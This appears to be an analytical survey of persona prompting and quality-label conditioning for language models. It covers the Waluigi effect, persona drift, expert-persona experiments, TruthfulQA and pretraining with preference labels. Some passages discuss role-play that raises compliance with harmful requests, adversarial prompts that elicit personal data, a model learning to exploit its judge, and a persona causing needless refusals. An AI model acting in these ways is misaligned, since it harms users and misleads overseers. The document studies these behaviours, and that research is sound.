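Asking for an author who seems at least two standard deviations above average works well here, but asking for one who seems at least four above is nearly useless. A thousandth of the texts are by false geniuses, and real authors at that level are about thirty times rarer, so most of the authors who seem that good are false geniuses.

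Thomas and Kwa's model can't account for Jane's accuracy of 0.51, which is well below the 0.78 that the language model achieved with no description. They show that selection never does worse than picking at random if value and error are independent. Jane's description breaks that assumption because it moves the prediction into a kind of text where speakers are less accurate to begin with. A reader of their post similarly objected that a measure may track value in the ordinary cases that inspired it and lose all connection with value elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. Thomas and Kwa replied to critics that earlier work had already covered how optimising for one goal can damage another, and that they wanted to show bad outcomes are possible even with independent errors.

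They were thinking of people who ask an AI for alignment research and keep the documents that human raters like best. If raters' errors have heavy tails, the top-rated document may be no better than a random one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that a penalty for moving away from the base model does not solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

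This suggests a rough stopping rule for prompt writers. Another claim about the author is worth adding only if it is more likely to accompany text by a real author of that quality than text by someone inventing one. "She has practised medicine for twenty years" probably passes, and "she has never made a mistake" probably doesn't. Nobody has measured these tails for real prompts. They are presumably lightest for work such as formal proofs, which a computer can check, and heavier for moral advice, where an inventor can easily sound wise.

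### The Waluigi conjecture

Nardo also proposed that a virtuous character tends to turn into its opposite, and named this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. According to Nardo, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get it to show the exact opposite, and prompting is supposed to have the same effect. In the essay's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob eagerly agrees, "Boo France." A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast. A model trained on novels should assign some probability to that too.

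The first of three arguments for the effect is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a simpler version of this with 2,500 prompts that forbade a word, such as asking for the capital of France without "Paris". Models often said the forbidden word anyway. Successful bans lowered the word's probability much more than failed ones, which sometimes didn't lower it at all. This mostly looks like weak suppression of the word rather than a character secretly rebelling against the rule. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) did report a rebound after negation, but it measured the probabilities of words, not the text that models wrote. It suggests that telling a model what to focus on may work better than telling it what to avoid. That would be a reason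 against the long list of things that Alice never says, though neither experiment concerns a character's morals.

The second argument is that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, but once a prompt has described someone polite, liberal and honest, reversing those traits takes very little more. But *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* points out that a character can have several opposites. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, so someone still has to specify which traits to reverse. The argument also shows only that the opposite is easy to describe, and gives no reason for a model to switch to it unprompted.

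The third argument comes from the structure of stories. Anyone who meets the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can guess that a villain like Cruella de Vil is coming. This is a good reason to expect a villain in the story, but the couple never become villains themselves.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat a network as a combination of personas, multiplying their probability distributions together after raising each to the power of its weight. They proved that if a benevolent persona gains weight while the network's overall output has to stay almost the same, either other benevolent personas must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. They also proved that, for the same small change to the network, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening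 the good one alone.

The first theorem requires that the output barely change. That may suit fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but a prompt is meant to change the output a great deal. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified such personas in any particular model.

### Whether the flip is permanent

Nardo conjectured that the bad characters are "attractor states", which a conversation eventually enters and does not leave. A secret villain can behave well indefinitely, so good behaviour never rules it out, whereas one openly villainous line rules out the honest hero. Nardo's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot (also known as Sydney), which turned rude in published conversations from early 2023 and never became polite again.

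A reader answered the theoretical part with a small calculation. Suppose that Luigi always outputs A, that Waluigi outputs A or B with equal chance, and that each starts with a probability of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten of them the probability of Waluigi is 1 in 1,025. The chance that a B ever appears is only 50%, Waluigi's starting probability. Good behaviour is therefore evidence for Luigi, though never proof. Nardo agreed that the original argument was "sloppy".

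Other readers tried to defend the argument by pointing out that a model can only take in a limited amount of text. If its context holds only the last ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear, after about 2,000 outputs on average. But with a context of 100 outputs, the average wait is more than 10³⁰ outputs, so the flip would practically never happen.

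A villain who slips less often is much harder to exclude. If Waluigi outputs B only once in a thousand times, its probability is still above 47% after 100 As. Nardo replied similarly that training has presumably removed the characters who misbehave half the time, and that each remaining one may misbehave only after a particular phrase. This version of the argument is hard to refute, but it no longer implies that a long, ordinary conversation will go bad by itself.

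Limited memory also makes it easier for the model to return to a polite character. If a rude character is polite for long enough, the rude lines drop out of the model's context window. Readers mentioned stories in which villains reform or a gruff manner hides a kind heart, though these are probably rarer than stories of betrayal. Several had seen ChatGPT return to its usual manner after a bad reply, and one noted that in Nardo's main Bing example the user never tried to steer the conversation back. Nardo eventually conceded that the transitions are not inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong word.

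Research from 2026 on long conversations mostly finds that personas fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models gradually lose an assigned role, in one case within eight rounds, and revert to their default patterns. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also describes replies sliding back toward the underlying model's generic habits. A wise character who fades this way becomes ordinary rather than wicked, which is still a problem for anyone relying on its wisdom.

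Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors directly by having copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, in most cases for 20 turns, and comparing where the conversations ended up. Each model settled into its own region of a space that represents the meaning of text, even when the copies had no side to defend. So the models did have attractors of a kind, but these were mostly habits of style, such as commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk, over 90% of their conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude toward near-wordless symbols, so if anything the copies became too agreeable.

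The evidence on permanence is fairly unfavourable to the conjecture, although it comes from post-trained assistants, not base models continuing a story about a saint. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions. Many drifted away from their assistant persona, but inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models along a direction in their internal activity that separates the default assistant from other characters. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can fall into a character it cannot leave.

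Lu and colleagues had a model play a role, then made a harmful request. The model was more likely to comply the further the role had taken it from the assistant. The role itself also mattered, since the "demon" role produced more harmful answers than the "angel" role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

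## Expert and helpful personas in controlled tests

Companies that build language models often advise users to give the model a persona. Google's guide recommends assigning a role, Anthropic's documentation has a template that begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer". This praise is much milder than claiming an IQ of 9000, and people introduce real experts in roughly this way. If describing a good author is enough to get better work from a model, prompts like these should improve its results.

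### The Wharton experiment

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Prompting Science report from the Wharton School, tested the advice on six post-trained models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts with full web access get 34%. The second was 300 questions from the engineering, law and chemistry parts of MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

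One of the twelve prompt conditions was a baseline with no persona. Eight told the model that it was a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three described a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt, giving 4,950 answers on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro for each pairing of model and prompt.

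On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model. The only statistically significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). The experiment made dozens of comparisons, so one odd result this strong could easily be due to chance. All three low-knowledge personas reduced o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also reduced GPT-4o's.

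Results were similar on MMLU-Pro. No expert persona significantly improved performance in five of the six models, and nine differences from the baseline were significantly negative. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made modest gains with five expert personas (8.9 points with the engineer, for example) and did worse with the toddler and layperson personas. Five gains in the same model are harder to dismiss as chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed none of them, and Basil and colleagues suspect the effect is peculiar to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

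Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On GPQA Diamond, a physics expert persona did no better than the baseline on physics questions, and neither did a mathematician or an economist persona. When given a mismatched expert persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. Refusing is quite a good prediction of what a historian would say about organic chemistry, but it is a bad result for the user, because the model withheld answers that it might well have got right without the persona.

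### Why lowering a score is easier than raising it

One explanation for the asymmetry is that post-training has already selected a competent persona. In the earlier example, careful authors started with only 10% of the weight, so evidence that favoured them over careless authors by fifty to one raised accuracy from 46% to 87%. If post-training had raised their weight to 95%, accuracy would start at about 92%. The same evidence would then add less than three points, while equally strong evidence for careless authors would cut accuracy to 55%.

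This would also fit a comment by Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would help a lot, "but it matters less today".

There are simpler explanations, though. A persona can bring out knowledge that a model has but cannot add any, and on PhD-level questions the model may have nothing more to bring out. The low-knowledge prompts are also close to instructions to make mistakes, so a model that follows instructions will do worse with them whether or not it is predicting an author.

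Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, suggest that a persona interferes with recall. They tested six post-trained models with twelve personas, each written at several lengths. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one. They propose that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that makes it worse at remembering facts.

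Two of their results favour interference over the simple mixture account. Longer descriptions of an expert reduced accuracy more than short ones, although they should be at least as good evidence for an expert. Models that developers had optimised more heavily to obey system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) also lost more accuracy. Post-training may still have selected a competent persona, but these results suggest that the small losses from expert personas have a separate cause.

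The same personas helped with other things. On a test where another model grades open-ended answers out of ten, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, largely through better format and tone, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. On one benchmark, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for attempts to bypass its safeguards from 53.2% to 70.9%. But in models retrained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, refusals stayed at 0% with every persona, because the retraining had wiped out the earlier safety training. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived training. Refusal rate is also a weak measure of good character, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

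The Wharton result is strong evidence about the popular habit of assigning expert personas, but weaker evidence about the strategy of predicting a good author. All six models were post-trained, and none is a leading model today. Every condition, including the baseline, used a system prompt that began "You are a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the effect of adding a job title to a prompt that already mildly praised the model. The questions also had known factual answers, and a persona that doesn't improve a model's chemistry answers could still change its advice to someone with a dying parent. The best-known tests on base models are older.

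### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA*, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They mainly tested models with no post-training. Within each family of GPT-style models, the largest models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if models that predict text better also predict popular mistakes better.

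TruthfulQA also tested the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, using several different prompts. The default prompt listed six trivia questions with good answers, including "I have no comment" in reply to a question about the square root of a banana. The "helpful" prompt kept the same questions and answers but introduced them as the work of a Professor Smith, who had been told to take questions literally, research them carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Another prompt showed questions answered as a conspiracy theorist would answer them. Two more imitated an online chat and a blog post, without describing the writer as careful.

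| Prompt | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The description of Professor Smith nearly tripled the share of answers scored as true, as the first column shows. The default prompt contains the same examples, so the description alone accounts for the increase. But the scoring counted "I have no comment" as true, and 34.5 of the 37.7 points gained over the default came from true answers that gave no useful information. The share of answers that were both true and informative barely rose, and it was slightly higher with no prompt at all. The human participant scored 87% on that measure.

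The professor prompt made the model decline selectively, however. Among informative answers, the share that was true rose from 19% with the default prompt to 34% with the professor prompt, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This is a form of carefulness, and it is useful where a false answer does more harm than no answer. A prompt written as a chat between two strangers raised the share to 31%, though it didn't describe a careful person.

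The asymmetry from the Wharton study appears here too. The conspiracy theorist prompt cut true and informative answers to 10.9%, while no prompt raised them above 24%. Since GPT-3 had no post-training, a persona selected in post-training can't fully explain the asymmetry. The comparison is somewhat unfair to good personas, though, because the conspiracy prompt demonstrated bad answers to similar questions, while the professor prompt's examples were easy trivia. The researchers also removed many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly with the default prompt, which makes that prompt look worse than the others. On the 380 questions not filtered this way, the professor prompt still scored about twice as high for truthfulness as the default.

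### Fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant

A few months later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried showing models a good character instead of describing one, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their 4,600-word "HHH prompt" (for helpful, honest and harmless) contains 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had built any tests, and included no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request.

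"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) tested a prompt made of example conversations with a helpful AI assistant. The pretrained models it used had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The main test checked which reply each model favoured in about 200 pairs, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and an "other" category. The prompt improved the models' choices, and it helped larger models more. Choices on harmlessness also improved, although the example conversations never demonstrate it.

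This last result is good evidence for the idea behind the strategy. Someone who has been considerate and accurate through 14 conversations probably wouldn't help a stranger build a bomb, and the larger models seem to have learned that connection. A prompt writer may therefore not need to show every virtue the character should have. The test only measured which of two prepared replies a model preferred, but the researchers also saw models actively avoid harmful behaviour in open conversation.

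The prompt also changed what models wrote. Askell and colleagues had models continue 1,000 openings from internet text, half of them labelled toxic. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for the toxic openings it did so more in larger models. On two programming tests, using versions further trained on code, the prompt worsened the small models' results but improved those of the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. When contractors compared models in conversation, they preferred models prompted with the 14 conversations to models prompted with only one. The comparison included no unprompted model because it would not have kept to the dialogue format.

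Because the prompt took up space in the context window, the researchers built it into the network with a method they called context distillation. It trains a new model to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, and p_θ is the model in training. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far p_θ's predictions without the prompt are from p₀'s predictions with it. Distillation differs from training on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will predict 64 next, but training a model on that list won't make it open a new document with 64, although it will pick up the counting quickly once it sees some. Distillation gave results close to prompting on most tests, and contractors preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time.

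Askell and colleagues' own prompt worked fairly well, but they did not think prompting would be enough for alignment. They worried that a prompt may only teach a model to imitate some mixture of its training data, and so never do better than that data. They also wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and feared that a prompt would only make it seem honest. For example, a model imitating a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. These worries are early versions of two of the main objections to the strategy, the corpus ceiling and imagined virtue.

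### Three examples in place of post-training

By 2023 most chatbots relied on post-training, and some researchers asked how much of it a prompt could replace. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) used the base version of Llama-2. For each new request, a search program retrieved similar requests from a set of 9,716, along with GPT-3.5's replies to them, and added both to the prompt. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues then found that three fixed examples worked better than retrieved ones. Their method, URIAL, uses a 1,011-token prompt that gives a general description of a good assistant, followed by the three examples.

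They expected this to work because they had compared base models with their post-trained versions token by token. They took replies from a post-trained Llama-2 model and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The differences were mostly in words that set a style, such as "Thank" and "However", or that begin a refusal or a warning. Facts, such as the name of a dog breed, usually matched the base model's choice.

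"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested URIAL on 1,000 requests, with OpenAI models grading the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official post-trained version. Base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its post-trained version, but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its post-trained version, at 4.33 against 4.47. Safety improved most. Base Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 on it with only a simple question template and 4.96 with URIAL. One of the examples in URIAL's prompt answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money, so the prompt demonstrated safe behaviour directly, unlike the HHH prompt.

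*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL more strictly, using MT-Bench, an established test with a follow-up question in each conversation. URIAL scored lower than official post-trained models in nearly every case. GPT-4's base model averaged 6.50 out of 10 with URIAL, while the post-trained GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges, and adding a second turn to them raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more high-quality examples also helped at first, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

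Zhao and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately, using the base version of Mistral-7B. Removing the description of the good assistant made no clear difference, with or without examples, whereas each added example improved the first reply. They also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from always choosing the most probable token. With that setting, the base model scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The quality of the examples also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when six example answers were paired with the right questions, but 2.13 when they were paired with the wrong ones.

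The description of Professor Smith, by contrast, changed a base model's answers a great deal. This is probably because it gives a rule for when to say "I have no comment", a reply that the examples also show, while URIAL's description lists general virtues such as honesty and politeness. A description seems to work better when it gives the model information about the next answer that the examples don't.

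*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports that a base model needs the examples for only part of each reply, and that a method built on this does about as well as common forms of post-training. But these tests mostly measure whether a model behaves like a pleasant chatbot. They show that a short demonstration can bring out an assistant's manner, which is different from good judgment on a hard question.

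### Ethicists, exemplars and moral advice

A few recent experiments test moral judgment directly. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave four personas to Kimi-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3. The Socratic persona asks probing questions and refuses to give direct answers. The Guardian Angel offers warmth and emotional support. The Rational Counselor weighs costs, benefits and principles. The Virtue Exemplar, modelled on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, is instructed to combine the inquiry, care and analysis of the other three and adjust the balance to the situation.

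Each model played each persona in six dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman learns that her fetus has Down syndrome and disagrees with her husband about ending the pregnancy. In another, a doctor has one organ for two patients, a young unemployed person with a history of alcohol abuse and an elderly philanthropist. Every dialogue had three rounds. The user asked for help, then responded with hesitation or resistance, then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. This produced 120 dialogues and 360 replies. Raters scored them from 1 to 7 on support for the user's autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotion, value neutrality, constructive challenge and relationship building.

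| Persona | Average score | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian Angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |
| Rational Counselor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the Virtue Exemplar was the best persona overall, based on a final score that multiplies the average of six ratings by a measure of how even they were. On the average alone, it came third. Its prompt told it to balance the strengths of the other personas, so a high score for balance mainly shows that the models followed the prompt. They also found that the best persona depended on the case. The Guardian Angel did best in medical crises, and the Socratic persona did best on questions about the meaning of life.

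The study had no condition without a persona, which leaves open the main question of whether the exemplar improved on the models' usual advice. Two raters scored about a fifth of the material together, and the principal researcher scored the rest alone. The transcripts were unlabelled, but a persona that answers everything with a question is easy to recognise. The ratings also measure a style of counselling in which value neutrality is a merit, so a wise adviser would lose marks for telling someone plainly that they were about to do wrong.

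Other work shows that personas can change models' moral answers considerably, but not that they improve them. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 post-trained models on a 30-item questionnaire about moral values, which each model answered ten times as each of 100 characters. A model's average answer to a question typically varied by about 0.7 to 1 point between characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. This variation was similar across models, with the most changeable varying only 1.6 times as much as the least. The models differed far more in how consistently they answered as the same character, with the best about 33 times as stable as the worst.

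The direction of the change is hard to predict. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas made GPT-4o blame the narrator of a dilemma more than it did by default, but made Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blame the narrator less. So the pattern in the Wharton study, where personas usually did little better than the default, may not carry over to values. Without an answer key, an improvement in values would also be hard to recognise. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses 360 test items to identify a model's ethical outlook. One item tests whether the model agrees that it strives to develop virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion, but a persona based on a fictional saint would agree as readily as one based on a real saint.

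None of these persona experiments reports results for base models, the kind of model the original strategy was about. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) comes closer, testing the base versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on moral judgments. One of its baselines is a carefully optimised prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant, and the paper describes this as a substantial improvement over asking without the prompt. But the character in that prompt is a general assistant, so the result doesn't show whether a base model gives better moral answers when it predicts someone wise.

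## Training on text labelled with quality scores

A prompt that describes its author as careful is weak evidence that the author is careful, because anyone can write such a description. Developers who control a model's training can give it stronger evidence by having someone other than its author judge each text in the corpus, and labelling the text with that judgement.

1. People, a classifier or another language model score each piece of text in the training corpus.
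2. The developers write the score in front of the text, as a number or as a label such as "good" or "bad".
3. They train the model to predict text as usual. Because the label comes first, the model learns how well-scored text differs from badly scored text.
4. To use the finished model, they begin the prompt with a high score, and the model continues with the kind of text that tended to get that score.

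By Bayes' rule, an ideal model prompted with "good" would produce each text with a probability proportional to

P(text) × P(good | text)

P(text) is how common the text is in the corpus, and P(good | text) is the chance that the scorer calls it good. Authors' claims about themselves affect the result only if they sway the scorer. Suppose again that careful authors wrote 10% of the relevant text, and that the scorer approves of 80% of their work but only 5% of everyone else's. The label then raises the weight on careful authors from 10% to 64%, even if every careless author claims to be careful.

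A person who types "good" into a prompt is also just making a claim. But in training, the label appeared only on text that had scored well, so the model had reason to rely on it, as with the metadata that Hubinger and colleagues proposed. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the difference labels make with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to infer the source from the preceding text, so a few Reddit-like sentences can push it into writing like Reddit. Providing the source as a separate input removes the need to infer it.

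### The 2023 experiment

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test of the method on language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each, which was small even then. The models had to avoid offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, or Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. Despite the paper's title, software rather than people scored the text, using a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker. The researchers marked each sentence or line of code "good" or "bad" depending on whether its score passed a threshold.

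The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. Models trained with labels did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on a programming test, and their text was somewhat less varied.

An alternative to labelling the bad text is to delete it. Deletion was often the second-best method, and it beat labelling on code style. But on two of the three tasks, it produced the models whose output differed most from GPT-3's, and the researchers used similarity to GPT-3 as a measure of general ability. A model trained on labelled text and prompted with "good" imitates roughly the text that a filter would have kept, but it has also learned facts and grammar from the rest.

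Labels worked best when they were present from the start. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the last half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts meant to provoke bad output, keeping the most successful ones as examples for the next round. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to leak as much personal information as a model given labels late in training leaked after one. But every model kept getting worse as the rounds went on, with no sign of levelling off.

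These are large effects, but the same software scored both the training text and the results. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn what a scorer measures, not whether the scorer measures the right thing. Avoiding insults is also a much lower standard than giving wise advice. The researchers tried reinforcement learning too, but left it out because their results were not competitive, so the paper has no comparison with RLHF.

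### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since used labels on larger models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of documents, much as the 2023 proposal to predict careful researchers suggested. This improved models with 1.6 billion parameters on three corpora. Putting a chosen address in the prompt could improve results further and make harmful output less likely.

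In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label to steer a model away from unsafe text instead of towards good text. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages in the corpus of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the model writes, a search program looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. After further training on harmless maths problems, which tends to erode safety training, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had seen the tag only in post-training. The first model's corpus also contained rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, which alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the tag accounts for only part of the reduction. Training on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, which also supports labelling bad text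 instead of deleting it.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares introducing this material at different points in training. Steering by the tag worked best when the material was included from the start. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when it was introduced after 20% or 60% of training.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to predicting a good author. A language model rated documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and gave each an overall label from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with labels on only the maths and code documents, averaged 48.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 35.8% to 50.2%.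 In a related experiment, the advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers left the label out of the prompt.

This is a much better result than the Wharton study got by telling chatbots they were experts. The experiments are not directly comparable, since a post-trained chatbot may already be predicting its best authors. But they suggest that praise in a prompt is far more useful once training has given it a reliable meaning.

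The judge's criteria limit how good a label can be. Cui and colleagues also trained models on documents that began with written critiques instead of labels. Compared with ordinary training, this raised one programming score from 35.7% to 45.9% but lowered another from 49.6% to 47.5%. They attribute the drop to criteria designed for general prose, which don't cover whether code is correct.

Labels can also stay effective despite later text in the prompt. Castillo and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model a separate input describing 844 features of the text to come, which the text itself cannot alter. They used this input to make the model write about chosen concepts, while an attacker added words to the prompt to stop it. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, whereas a similar-sized model steered by an ordinary prompt kept 26%. A protected label could help keep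 a wise persona from fading during a conversation, though nobody has tried this with wisdom. Labelling enough text to train without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

### Conditioning compared with RLHF

Some alignment researchers prefer this kind of conditioning to RLHF. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever text raters score highest. A model conditioned on a score is still a predictor, and its outputs approximate the whole range of texts that earned that score.

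Suppose two answers to a question are equally common in the corpus, and raters approve of the first 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. A model conditioned on approval gives the first answer 53% of the time, whereas a model trained purely to maximise approval always gives the first. The conditioned model is therefore more useful to someone who wants several different drafts to choose from.

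Conditioning also lets developers ask for a high score that human authors regularly get. RLHF optimizes for the highest score available, including scores that a text can only get by exploiting the raters' biases. If the noisy-proxy analysis is right, those errors do the most damage at the very top scores.

RLHF and conditioning differ only in degree, however. In the ideal case, RLHF with a KL penalty is itself a Bayesian update, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) gives the reward and penalty at which it matches conditioning exactly. RLHF is more extreme than conditioning only when its penalty is weaker than that. Conditioning may not produce a tamer character either, because the texts that raters like best probably come from a capable, purposeful persona with either method.

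Supporters of conditioning concede that it has drawbacks. They expect worse performance, because learning the full range of texts at every score is harder than learning to produce one good answer. Variety also matters less for an agent that acts in the world than for a model that writes drafts. And conditioning on an extreme score exploits raters, as optimizing for the score also does, because the problem is the texts that get such scores, however a model finds them.

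The essay *safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests recovering some of the lost performance by having the model produce new outputs and training it further on them. Luo and colleagues did something similar with written feedback. They had GPT-5-nano comment on a 7-billion-parameter base model's answers, then trained the model to predict each answer given the comment. This raised its average on five maths benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%. They then had the model answer new questions as if it had already received praise, collected new comments, and trained it on those answers and comments. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning on GPT-5-nano's numerical scores (38.4%).

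The reinforcement-learned model got higher scores from the judge at similar accuracy. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it had learned to exploit the judge, which is indirect evidence for the argument about exploitation. On one benchmark, the conditioned model was right 68.5% of the time when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained scathing criticism. The original model was right 63.8% of the time. As in the persona experiments, it was much easier to make the answers worse than better.

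However, repeated rounds gradually remove the advantage of conditioning. In the example with two answers, each round multiplies the odds of the first answer by 90/80. Its share is 53% after one round and 91% after twenty, close to what maximising would give. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of feedback loop when some of the praise mentioned conciseness. The answers got shorter and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

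### Selecting for luck

Conditioning on results has a further problem, which researchers found in agents that play games and control robots. These agents learn to predict an action from the total reward that followed it, and developers then prompt them with a high reward.

A corpus might contain 1,000 letters of financial advice. Half recommend a fund that reliably gains 5%. The other half recommend a share that has a one in ten chance of tripling and otherwise becomes worthless, an average loss of 70%. The developers label each letter with what happened to the reader's savings. If they then prompt the model for a letter whose reader tripled their money, it will recommend the share, because all 50 such letters did. If they prompt it for a letter whose reader made any money, it will recommend the fund 91% of the time, because 500 of the 550 matching letters did.

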